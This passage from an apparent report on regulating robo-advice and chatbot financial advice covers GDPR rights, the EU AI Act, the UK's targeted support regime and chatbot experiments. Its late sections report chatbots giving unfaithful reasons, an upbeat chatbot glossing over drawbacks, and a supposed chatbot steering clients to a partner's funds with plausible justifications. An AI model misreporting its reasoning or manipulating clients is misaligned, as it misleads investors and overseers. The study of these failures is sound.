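The argument is weaker for other things a robo-adviser does. If Elena has authorised the firm to manage her portfolio, its software can sell her funds without asking her each time. A routine sale that moves 2% of her money would hardly affect her significantly, but a switch of all her savings into shares could. She also can't overrule the software if it rejects her as a client, though she may be able to go to another firm. Services that invest by default, which did best in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, may therefore owe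 clients more explanation than services that only advise.

Elena has some rights whether or not there is a decision. She can obtain a copy of her personal data, including data the firm has generated about her. She could therefore ask for her risk profile, even if the firm had inferred it from her behaviour and never shown it to her.

### What the firm must explain, and what it can keep secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a mobile operator's refusal to give an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the agency had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good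 credit. It refused to reveal more, saying that its method was a trade secret.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the agency should also disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

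The Court of Justice confirmed that people subject to automated decisions have a genuine right to an explanation. It held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation, and the firm can't avoid its duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

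A robo-adviser could easily give Elena a counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had needed the money in ten years instead of four, we would have recommended 50% in shares." The firm can work this out by rerunning its real model with one answer changed, whether the model is a neural network or a scorecard. The explanation gives Elena something to contest if, for example, she typed the wrong date.

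The words "actually applied" rule out some explanations. A robo-adviser covered by the ruling can't rely on a plausible paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards unless it matches what the system did. Relying on a SHAP ranking that changes from one run to the next would also be risky. In these cases the GDPR requires more than the rules on suitability statements do, because a good justification of the portfolio would not be enough if the firm had reached it in another way.

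A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the client's case by case. A country can't deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. Elena may therefore never see the formula, but the firm can't decide that on its own by calling it secret.

Counterfactuals should make this conflict less common, because one or two of them reveal little about the formula. A competitor could learn much more by completing the public questionnaire thousands of times, as Scherer and Lehner's software did. If a few examples would answer Elena's question, a firm has a weak case for refusing them on grounds of secrecy.

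### Where the AI Act leaves investment advice

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. Annex III lists many of these, including two in finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. A service that recommends funds within an *assurance-vie* contract should also fall outside the list, because it helps choose funds and does not price insurance.

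The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties attached to Annex III but did not change the annex itself. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the technical standards that firms needed to show compliance were not ready. Several other duties apply to robo-advisers that use AI, whether or not the use is high-risk.

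| Rule | Does it apply to a robo-adviser? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative or exploitative uses of AI | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Yes | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | Yes, if it uses one and this isn't obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | Mainly the company that provides the AI system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
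| High-risk duties under Annex III | Not for investment advice alone | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Even these duties apply only if the service uses AI as the Act defines it. The definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A scorecard like the French firm's is therefore probably outside the Act, while Pishehvar's neural networks would be covered. This gives firms only a small reason to prefer simple models, because the duties on AI-based advice are light.

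Oddly, under this list, software that decides whether Elena can borrow €500 may be high-risk, but software that tells her how to invest €20,000 is not. Classing investment advice software as high-risk would add requirements that MiFID II doesn't clearly impose, though one defence of leaving it out is that MiFID II already regulates the advice and holds the firm responsible for it. The company behind the system would have to document what it is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter, and enter a short description of its inputs and operating logic in an EU database. Such public descriptions would be useful for robo-advice, since most services in the 2018 survey did not disclose their method.

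The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only those based on systems listed in Annex III. Elena would have to rely on MiFID II and, if there has been a decision, on the GDPR. The chatbot rule requires that she be told she is talking to a machine, which may stop her from trusting it as she would a person, but it does not require an explanation of the 20%.

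### Lighter checks for simple products

The next major change to MiFID II will come from the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of reforms that the European Commission proposed in May 2023 to encourage more people to invest. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise in December 2025, and both sides approved it at committee level in June 2026. In its August *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the Commission expected final votes in the last quarter of 2026 and publication by January 2027. On that timetable, the new rules would apply from July 2029.

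The agreed text limits suitability assessments to necessary information and puts more emphasis on diversification and the ability to bear losses. Firms would have to explain to clients why they are asking questions and what could happen if the answers are wrong or missing. If a client asked, the firm would also have to share the information it had collected. Elena might then take more care over the date she needs the deposit, and could more easily spot a mistake.

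The reform also introduces "simple advice", which covers only well-diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products. A firm that gives it would not have to ask about the client's knowledge and experience. It could skip asking Elena whether she had ever owned shares, but it would still have to ask about her finances, objectives and tolerance for risk, and check that she could afford to lose the money.

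There is a good case for dropping questions about clients' investment knowledge. The mean-variance rule has no term for knowledge, so a novice and an expert with the same finances and the same aversion to risk should hold the same portfolio. European services typically lower the risk profile of clients who answer these questions badly, which may keep some people out of shares for no good financial reason. Without the questions, services would also collect less data and have one fewer factor to explain.

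Clients may take "simple" to mean "safe". A low-cost fund of global shares is well diversified and easy to describe, but it can still lose 40% in a crash. An experienced investor knows this, but a novice may not, and the firm is less likely to find out if it skips the knowledge questions. The firm could reduce this risk by showing all clients the possible loss in euros, even those who say they understand shares.

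Simple advice would favour standard products but would not necessarily be less personalised. A firm could use only one share index fund and one bond index fund and still vary the mix with each client's age, wealth and plans, as the Swedish pension rule does. Pishehvar's system would be less likely to qualify, because a portfolio of ten large American shares is hard to call well diversified. Much depends on how ESMA defines the eligible products and the conditions for advising on them in its proposals, which are due by 1 October 2027.

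As well as relying on explanation, the reform requires firms to check that investment products offer value for money compared with similar ones. This is meant to keep products with much higher costs and much worse performance off the market. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* notes that the final test is less formulaic than the one originally proposed, and that member states may ban commissions paid to sellers. These rules could protect Elena from an overpriced fund even if she never read her suitability statement. The Commission has also asked ESMA to test consumer disclosures on their intended readers where feasible. The results could show before 2029 whether people understand them any better than Robex's participants did.

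## The United Kingdom's targeted support: suggestions designed for groups

Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms in the United Kingdom have been able to recommend investments without fully assessing the individual client, as long as the recommendation suits a group the client belongs to. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), calls this service targeted support. It goes further than the EU's planned "simple advice", which would let firms skip their questions about a client's knowledge and experience.

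### Between guidance and advice

British rules distinguish between guidance and advice. Guidance is general information, such as a web page on how share funds work, and leaves the decision to the customer. Regulated advice includes a personal recommendation, and the adviser must first check that it suits the client. Suppose a bank can see that a customer has kept £30,000 in a savings account for years. If it sends her a page about investing, she may not know what to do with it. If it tells her to put £18,000 into a particular fund, it is giving regulated advice and must follow the full rules. According to the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), firms hold back from giving specific help in case it counts as regulated advice.

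Many people can't afford full advice. Only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, and the FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Among investors aged 18 to 34, 45% used social media for research. British households kept 19% of their financial assets in funds, shares, bonds and similar investments, compared with 38% in the EU and 56% in the United States. These figures don't show how many people should invest more, since some will need their money soon or can't tolerate losses. The FCA estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade.

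### How a firm designs a suggestion

Under the rules, in the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a firm writes its recommendations before it knows who will receive them:

1. The firm chooses a situation that its customers share, such as holding more cash than they need.
2. It defines one or more consumer segments within that situation. Where characteristics matter, it lists those a client must have and those that rule her out.
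3. It writes a single ready-made suggestion for each segment, and must have reasonable grounds to think that this suits a person in the segment.
4. It confirms that a particular client is in the situation, has all the required characteristics and has none of the excluding ones. It can use data it already holds or ask her, but it must check with her anything that may be out of date.
5. It gives her the suggestion and tells her which characteristics define the segment.

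A segment must be detailed enough for the firm to judge what suits the people in it, but not so detailed that an investment adviser would associate it with "a comprehensive consideration" of someone's circumstances. This upper limit contrasts with EU law, which requires a minimum level of personalisation in advice. The FCA added the limit after consultation to keep targeted support distinct from other advice, but did not specify how many questions would exceed it.

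Firms can shorten the list of characteristics by making assumptions they have evidence for. But the FCA's *Targeted support* (2026) tells them not to assume anything that decides whether the suggestion is suitable. If a wrong assumption would create a more than negligible risk of an unsuitable suggestion, the firm should check the fact instead. Some decisions depend on too many individual details for this approach, so firms can't recommend a particular annuity or tell clients to combine their pensions.

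Targeted support should be easy to explain truthfully. The firm has to disclose the characteristics it used to place the client in her segment, and a plain list of them describes most of the model. The firm must also tell her that it has not considered her circumstances comprehensively and that the recommendation is not specific to her. The Treasury first planned to let firms provide this information shortly after the recommendation, but decided that they must provide both together, according to its *Targeted support consultation response*. The list still doesn't explain why the firm chose a particular fund for her segment.

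### One saver, two services

Megan, an invented client, is 45 and has £30,000 in a savings account and no investments. She spends £2,000 a month, so an emergency fund of six months' spending would take £12,000 and leave £18,000. Her bank has a segment for people with spare cash, no debts, no need for the money within five years and a moderate attitude to risk. She fits the segment, so the bank suggests putting the £18,000 into its moderate portfolio, which is half shares.

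A full adviser would ask about the rest of her life and learn that she has a very secure job, which could justify 80% in shares on the reasoning about safe salaries. The adviser would also learn that she has never taken up her employer's offer to match another £50 a month in pension contributions. The figures below use the cost formula from the section on standard portfolios, with the same return and risk for shares, and treat the rest of the portfolio as safe.

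| | Targeted support | Full advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | £18,000 in a portfolio with 50% in shares | £18,000 in a portfolio with 80% in shares, and £50 a month more into her pension |
| Yearly benefit compared with cash | About £250 | About £890, including £600 from her employer |
| Yearly fee for the advice | Possibly none | £135, at 0.75% |

The bank's suggestion would give Megan most of the gain available from investing the £18,000. Choosing the ideal mix would add only about £40 a year, much less than the adviser's fee. Full advice is worth paying for in her case only because of the pension offer, which has nothing to do with her portfolio. A firm could design a separate segment for people who are missing out on an employer's contributions, but a bank that earns money from its own funds has little reason to look for them.

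The suggestion is worth much less to a more cautious saver. Someone with Paul's risk aversion of 6 should hold about 26% in shares, so the moderate portfolio would leave them only about £14 a year better off than in cash. In its 2025 consultation, the FCA gave willingness to take investment risk as an example of what a firm might assume. It now allows this only where the assumption isn't material to suitability, which will seldom be the case when the suggestion is to move savings out of cash. A firm can simply ask the client to choose from a few risk categories.

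A missing fact would cost Megan the most if it reversed the recommendation. Suppose she is separating from her husband and may have to buy out his half of the house. She might still tick "no" when the bank asks whether she needs the money within five years, because nothing is settled. If she then had to sell after a 40% fall in shares, she would lose £3,600. An adviser who asked about her family would probably learn about the separation.

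### What a firm ought to know

Under the FCA's rules, a firm must not give a client a suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, something about her that indicates the suggestion may not be suitable. A firm ought to know a fact if it has the information, the information is relevant to suitability, and the part of the firm that provides targeted support can readily access it or should be able to. If Megan mentioned her marriage to the bank's mortgage team several years ago, the bank doesn't necessarily have to find the note. Firms also need not search through individual transactions, according to the FCA's guidance.

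This gives firms a reason to keep their data apart. If the bank shows the targeted-support team Megan's payments, and they include payments to a divorce lawyer, the team may have to notice them. If the payments stay in another system, the bank has a better defence when she complains. Data minimisation and the upper limit on detail are also reasons to keep the data separate.

The rule may also discourage firms from considering extra information that clients volunteer. The FCA allows a firm to continue if it is satisfied that the suggestion still suits the client. If the new information raises doubts, the firm should consider asking more questions, and can then try to place her in another segment. But it can also end the process, which is likely to be cheaper than having an employee review her circumstances. If Megan mentions her marriage, she could therefore miss out on a suggestion she would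 otherwise have received. A firm could also avoid receiving such information by using an online form with no space for comments.

Several parts of the regime work against this. The words "or ought to be" mean that a firm can't escape the rule by storing obvious warnings somewhere inconvenient. A firm must also confirm that a client lacks the excluding characteristics before giving her the suggestion, so it has to learn at least those facts. Holding more data also helps a firm find clients. For this reason, KPMG (2025) expects targeted support to be much easier to provide to existing customers, and it lists capturing the right amount of data among the main challenges.

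The rule therefore seems more likely to discourage firms from connecting data than from collecting it. That is good for privacy, and it does clients little harm when the suggestion is about their mix of shares and bonds. It does more harm when the firm misses a rare but important fact, such as a separation. The FCA could weaken the incentive not to connect data by making clear that it will treat a firm that looks for warning signs and misses one no more harshly than a firm that never looks.

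### What the FCA's experiment found

The Consumer Duty, the FCA's general standard for how firms treat retail customers, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes. Under the Duty, communications must equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. The targeted-support rules add that firms must test their disclosures and take reasonable steps to make sure that customers understand them. Publishing accurate text is therefore not enough to comply, though the rules don't set a pass mark for the tests.

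The FCA ran its own tests before it made the rules. For the test on investing, reported in *Reading between the lines*, Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,947 adults who had at least £1,000 in savings and seldom invested. Participants imagined that they had an emergency fund, extra savings and a moderate appetite for risk, then opened a message from their bank on a simulated phone. Eight versions of the message suggested investing the extra savings in a moderate-risk portfolio, with different supporting text, and a ninth gave only general guidance.

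People who saw a suggestion correctly answered an average of 7.78 out of 12 questions about it. Adding or removing supporting text made no significant difference to this score. About 1,000 people read each version, whereas Robex's groups of 32 were too small for a null result to mean much.

Listing the facts behind the suggestion, such as the person's age group and lack of debts (a feature-based explanation), did help in a narrower way. Without this list, participants' average score on three questions about key information fell from 2.11 to 1.93, and fewer than a quarter thought they had enough information to decide. Even with the full text, fewer than a third thought so. Participants who wanted more information mostly asked for a comparison with other options or details of the risks, which a list of their own characteristics does not provide.

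Participants were often unsure what kind of service they had received:

| Agreed that the message was | Suggestion with full text | General guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 82% | 75% |
| Clear | 80% | 73% |
| Supportive | 65% | 59% |
| Invasive of privacy | 39% | 32% |
| Intended as personalised financial advice | 51% | 40% |

Half of the people who saw the suggestion thought it was intended as personalised advice, although the text stated that it did "not fully consider your individual circumstances". Removing that sentence made no significant difference to what people thought the message was for. But 40% of those who saw general guidance made the same mistake, so the suggestion itself accounts for only about 11 percentage points. The FCA has since required firms to label each suggestion "Targeted Support", which may help. In the FCA's two pension experiments, fuller text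 generally improved understanding. That text stated clearly that the suggestion was not personalised advice, and the participants knew more about finance.

Almond and colleagues also found that 22% of participants chose to invest, 37% asked to see other options and 41% declined. Attitude to risk mattered far more than the wording. Among people who described themselves as very willing to take risks, 73% chose to invest, compared with 4% of the most cautious. Cautious people placed in a segment by mistake might therefore protect themselves by refusing. The keenest investors are more worrying, because they scored lowest on understanding and overestimated their scores by nearly three questions.

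Participants in the experiment risked no money, and the suggestion always fitted the imagined scenario. The FCA therefore measured whether people understood a suitable suggestion, but not whether they would reject an unsuitable one. A firm could use the same design to meet its own testing duty and learn nothing about whether customers rely on suggestions appropriately. It would learn more if it also showed some participants a suggestion meant for a different segment.

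### Supporters and critics

The main argument for the regime is that a bank can move someone like Megan from cash to a reasonable portfolio at almost no cost, while she might never receive full advice. The consumer organisation Which? (2025) supported the requirement to disclose the data behind each suggestion and the right to take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

This benefit depends on people acting on the suggestions, and the early evidence is discouraging. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw suggestions were no more likely to say they would invest or ask for other options than people who saw guidance. A survey by Dynamic Planner, which sells software to financial advisers, also found no significant difference in people's intention to act. Both studies measured intentions, and a single message is a weak test of a service that can contact people repeatedly. Still, if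 suggestions persuade only people whom guidance would also have persuaded, they won't add the £250 a year for someone like Megan.

City AM's *The FCA’s new targeted support regime risks further confusion for consumers* argues that the regime deliberately blurs the line between guidance and advice, because recommendations feel personal while firms insist that they aren't advice. The FCA's own wording supports this complaint. Its policy statement describes recommendations as "personal to the consumer", but firms must tell the consumer that they are "not specific" to her. Both can be true, because the firm addresses the recommendation to her but designed it for a group, though few clients are likely to work this out themselves.

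Firms generally can't accept commission from other companies for targeted support, but they can recommend their own funds and pay for the service from the profits. They must disclose if they considered only their own products. The FCA dropped a proposal to require firms to make sure that consumers understand how the firm is paid for the service. In its experiment, between 71% and 74% of people who saw a suggestion thought it was intended to make money for the bank. But the Schwab and Ally cases show that this general suspicion is not much use to a client who doesn't know which part of the portfolio earns the money. She would learn more from a sentence such as "We earn 0.6% a year on this fund and nothing if you stay in your savings account" than from a list of her characteristics.

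### The first eight months

Firms were slow to apply. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) counted 13 applicants by 1 July, up from seven in March. Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026) reported that 19 firms had permission by 2 December. Firms with permission may not have reached many clients. Barclays received permission in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout", according to Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026). The regime favours larger companies because a provider needs at least £500,000 of capital (Investment International).

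There are no published figures yet on how many people have received a suggestion, acted on it or benefited. The FCA intends to review the number of firms, customer uptake and the types of suggestion within two years of March 2026, when applications opened. It may not look at whether customers' outcomes are improving until after that.

Plum, a savings app that gained permission in October, plans to use AI to deliver targeted support (Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026)). Eight respondents to the FCA's consultation saw a tension between AI's ability to personalise advice closely and the regime's reliance on broad groups. The FCA replied that it was comfortable with its rules. However, if a service lets people describe their situation in their own words, they will volunteer far more than they would on a form. The firm will then have to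 decide much more often whether those details make the suggestion unsuitable.

The FCA is also making individual advice easier to provide. Wraight describes new rules, in force from 2 June 2027, for advice on a single decision such as how to invest some savings. The firm must check that its recommendation suits the particular client, but it can ask only relevant questions and doesn't need a long risk questionnaire. An adviser could ask Megan about her job and marriage without reviewing all her finances. Whether her employer's pension offer came up would depend on how narrowly the firm had defined the decision.

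## Chatbots that give investment advice

A bank that offers targeted support might withdraw its suggestion if Megan mentioned her separation, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would take the separation into account. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever they receive. Megan can describe her savings, job, marriage and worries in her own words, and nobody has to prepare a question, weight or consumer segment for each fact beforehand.

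The chatbot will also give her a reason, such as "You may have to buy out your husband's half of the house, so keep the £30,000 in savings until that is settled." This advice suits her better than the bank's moderate portfolio, and the reason is easier to follow than a bar chart. Each fact she adds seems to improve both the advice and the explanation, so the trade-off between them appears to go away.

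However, the same chatbot could write an equally fluent reason for the opposite advice: "Your job is very secure and you won't retire for twenty years, so put £18,000 into shares." Both sentences use true facts about Megan. A scorecard is less flexible because the firm takes its reasons from the arithmetic that produced the score. A chatbot's reason is useful to her only if the recommendation was based on that reason and on an accurate interpretation of her circumstances.

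### From answering questions to moving money

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when using AI. The examples here are invented.

| Megan's role | What the AI does with her £18,000 |
|---|---|
| Operator | Explains what a bond fund is when she asks |
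| Collaborator | Works out a savings plan with her |
| Consultant | Compares three funds and recommends one, and she decides |
| Approver | Prepares the purchase and waits for her to authorise it |
| Observer | Buys and sells within limits she has set, while she checks the results |

General-purpose chatbots can already do what the first three rows describe. Mills found that firms are now piloting and deploying AI that can take actions, which was largely absent in previous years, and he expects consumers to have agents that act for them soon. Megan would be an approver if she used Pishehvar's software, because it sends nothing to the broker without approval. Clients of ordinary robo-advisers that rebalance automatically are already observers, but those robo-advisers follow a fixed rule.

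Regulated firms are also trying out AI. NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows were in the first group to test AI applications in live markets with support from the FCA, which reports that some of the applications are meant to provide financial advice.

About 26% of the 5,026 consumers surveyed for Mills's review trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. In the same survey, 20% said they would probably or definitely use a tool that acted on its own within preset instructions or goals, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

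### An experiment with a chatbot adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could find out what investors wanted and help them choose suitable shares. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a story of 150 to 200 words, which contained three investment preferences without listing them. One investor liked fast-growing healthcare companies, another wanted steady dividends, and a third looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate swings in price.

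The chatbot first asked questions until it determined that it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored each company from 0 to 3 by counting how many of the investor's preferences it met, so the researchers knew the right order.

On average, the chatbot captured 70% of the preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert who held the same kind of conversation. It matched the expert for the healthcare investor (78%) and came close for the dividend investor (82% against 89%). For the investor who liked undervalued companies, it captured 53%, compared with 89% for the expert and 50% for guessing. The expert's figures come from just three conversations per investor, so 89% means eight preferences out of nine, but the gap for the third investor is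 too large to dismiss.

Participants and the model both caused mistakes. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares. Some asked for companies that sell non-essential goods but don't depend on the economic cycle, although sales of non-essential goods do depend on it. When people were unsure or contradicted themselves, the model sometimes recorded a preference they had not expressed. An adviser who knew the subject could have pointed out the contradiction.

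Takayanagi and colleagues measured the quality of the participants' choices by correlating their rankings with the expert's. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for random rankings. With four companies, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical orders gives 0.8. Each participant tried two versions of the chatbot. One group compared a version that had no information about the investor with one that had the preferences from the first conversation. The other group compared two personalised versions, one instructed to behave as an extroverted adviser and the other as a conscientious, more reserved one.

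| Version of the chatbot | Everyone | Most preferences captured | Most preferences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalisation clearly helped when the chatbot had profiled the investor correctly. When it had not, participants' rankings were slightly worse than random. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot steered these people towards the wrong companies. They may be right, but a participant who misread the story would have given the chatbot wrong answers and then ranked the companies badly whatever it told them. The averages also imply that the last column for the personalised group covers only about seven people.

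Participants could hardly tell the personalised adviser from the one that had no information about them. They rated how well it understood their needs at 5.72 out of 7 when it was personalised and 5.76 when it was not. Of seven such ratings, only the one for providing the necessary financial knowledge differed significantly (p = 0.026), and with seven comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The conversation itself may have felt personal even when the adviser knew nothing about the participant. In the digital-twin experiment, too, people's sense of personalisation rose without any change in the portfolio.

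Participants were more willing to use the extrovert again than the conscientious version (5.46 against 4.89, p = 0.005), although their choices were, if anything, worse after talking to it. The extrovert used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious version used more negative and uncertain language. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in the quality of choices, so it is not safe to conclude that a cheerful manner makes advice worse. There is firmer evidence that people like a cheerful adviser at least as much as a conscientious one even when it doesn't help them more. This fits the finding that Robex's text-message format raised trust in bad recommendations.

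The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in autumn 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably detect many of the contradictions it missed. A better model would give novices bad advice less often, but novices still know as little as they did in 2024 and might find its remaining mistakes even harder to spot.

### Whether the advice stays the same

In Bakshi and colleagues' 2026 audit of seven models, the recommended share of stocks moved by roughly 30 percentage points on average when a household's answer about its attitude to risk changed. For someone like Clara, a share of stocks that far from her ideal costs about €35 a year on €10,000.

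An adviser should respond when a client's attitude changes, so the movement in the share isn't necessarily a fault. But clients' answers about their attitude are unreliable, and the models' advice depended heavily on them even though the models had much other information about each household. A questionnaire that sorts people into five portfolios would have the same weakness, since moving one category can change the share by 25 points. On this evidence, chatbots still have the main problem of risk questionnaires.

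Chatbots can also give inconsistent advice. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a client who asks the same question twice can get two different portfolios. A change of phrasing that seems insignificant to her can also alter the answer. A firm can reduce the randomness, but it can't easily test every way clients might describe their circumstances. The models also change quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, so by the time researchers publish a test of a chatbot's advice, its users may already be using a different model.

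### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A reason can be true and sensible without being faithful. "You won't retire for twenty years" may be true of Megan and a good reason to hold shares, but have played no part in the model's choice of 60%.

Language models can easily produce reasons that don't reflect how they reached a recommendation. When an investor asks a chatbot why it recommended a portfolio, it writes a new passage that fits the conversation so far, including the recommendation. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more promising because the reasoning can influence the answer. But the written reasoning may still omit something that affected the recommendation.

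The chatbot might tell Megan to put 20% in shares because of her possible separation. Someone could test that explanation by asking for advice in twenty new conversations that mention the separation and twenty that don't. An average of 20% with the separation and 60% without it would mean that the separation affected the advice, while averages of about 20% in both groups would mean that it didn't. One conversation of each kind would not be enough, because the chatbot's answers vary even when the request is the same.

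Another test is to add an irrelevant remark, such as "My brother has done well with technology shares." If the chatbot then recommends a larger allocation to shares but attributes the increase to Megan's long horizon, its explanation is unfaithful. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar test in 2025, planting hints in quiz questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test used quiz questions rather than requests for investment advice, so these rates can't be applied to the chatbots people use today. But the results do show that a model's written reasoning can look complete while omitting what decided the answer.

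A scoring rule is much easier to check than a chatbot. If the French firm told a client that she would have scored 6 instead of 8 with a shorter horizon, anyone with the rule could enter that horizon and see whether the score was 6. One run would be enough, because the same inputs always produce the same score. This also matters legally, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires explanations of automated decisions to describe the procedure the firm "actually applied".

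Defenders of chatbots can fairly argue that human advisers give no better advice. Canadian clients' portfolios depended heavily on who advised them, and few of those advisers can have given that as a reason for their recommendations. However, a regulated adviser has to keep a record of the advice and answer for it.

Unfaithful reasons would be most harmful where the provider stands to gain from what the chatbot recommends. Mills warns that the owner of an AI tool that a consumer uses to search for and compare products could influence which ones she sees and how the tool ranks them. The consumer group Which? told the review that AI tools could enable "exploitative personalisation". A chatbot that favoured a partner's funds could give a client a plausible reason why each fund suited her circumstances. She would have even less cause for suspicion than Ally's clients, whose portfolios all held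 the same 30% in cash.

### What young investors believe about their protection

The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, so someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice normally can't get the compensation that may be available for unsuitable advice from a regulated firm. The FCA probably would regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice.

Many young investors don't know this. In July 2026 the regulator surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. It published the results in August as FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*:

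| Belief or attitude | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust AI tools | 56% |
| Trust social media influencers | 29% |
| Wrongly believe AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44% |
| Think it is fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output | 38% |
| Wrongly expect compensation if AI advice goes wrong | 32% |
| Know that AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |

For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about four points. People who think it is fine to rely on AI alone may not do so themselves, so the 38% probably overstates how many would. More surprisingly, at least 11% of respondents knew that AI could be wrong and still thought it fine to invest on its advice alone, because the 38% and the 73% in the last row add up to 111%. Reminding these respondents that chatbots make mistakes is unlikely to change their minds.

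Some older people don't know about redress either. In the survey for Mills's review, respondents were given the example of someone getting advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

Mills published his review on 6 July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions. He found the FCA's overall framework sound and thought AI could help with long-standing problems, such as the £300 billion that British savers keep in low-interest accounts. He also found that the risks change as people delegate more to AI. When AI only recommends, the main concerns are its accuracy and whether people rely on it too much. When AI acts for consumers, it also becomes harder to establish what they consented to, who is accountable and how they get their money back.

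Mills's first recommendation concerned the perimeter, the boundary between what the FCA regulates and what it doesn't. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, he said the FCA should examine the scale and effects of general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, including how people use them for savings, investments and pensions. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that Mills considered the perimeter broadly sound and saw pressure mainly from general-purpose AI. He also recommended, among other things, a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability and better AI tools for the FCA's supervisors.

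Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that the Mills review uses the term "advice-like support" for what chatbots already provide, which is highly personalised output that would count as regulated advice if it came from inside the regulatory perimeter. Under the current rules, customers can get personal advice most easily where they have the least protection. A bank that offers targeted support must not look too closely at a customer's circumstances, while an unregulated chatbot can take all of them into account and its provider has no duty to get the answer right.

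In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett disputes the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose models aren't receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are legal complications. The FCA's view is that these tools respond to prompts on any topic and aren't set up for financial advice. This description is accurate, but it makes little difference to a user who has just received a recommendation to buy a particular fund.

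The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (also reported in Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026)) but set no deadline. She said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear" (Professional Adviser, 2026). Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

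The FCA published examples of good and poor practice for regulated firms. The examples add no new requirements and cover topics such as testing results across customer groups and deciding who is responsible for a system. A firm that buys its chatbot from another company remains responsible for it. Rusu also said the FCA would work with AI companies and others on a framework for agents that act on customers' behalf.

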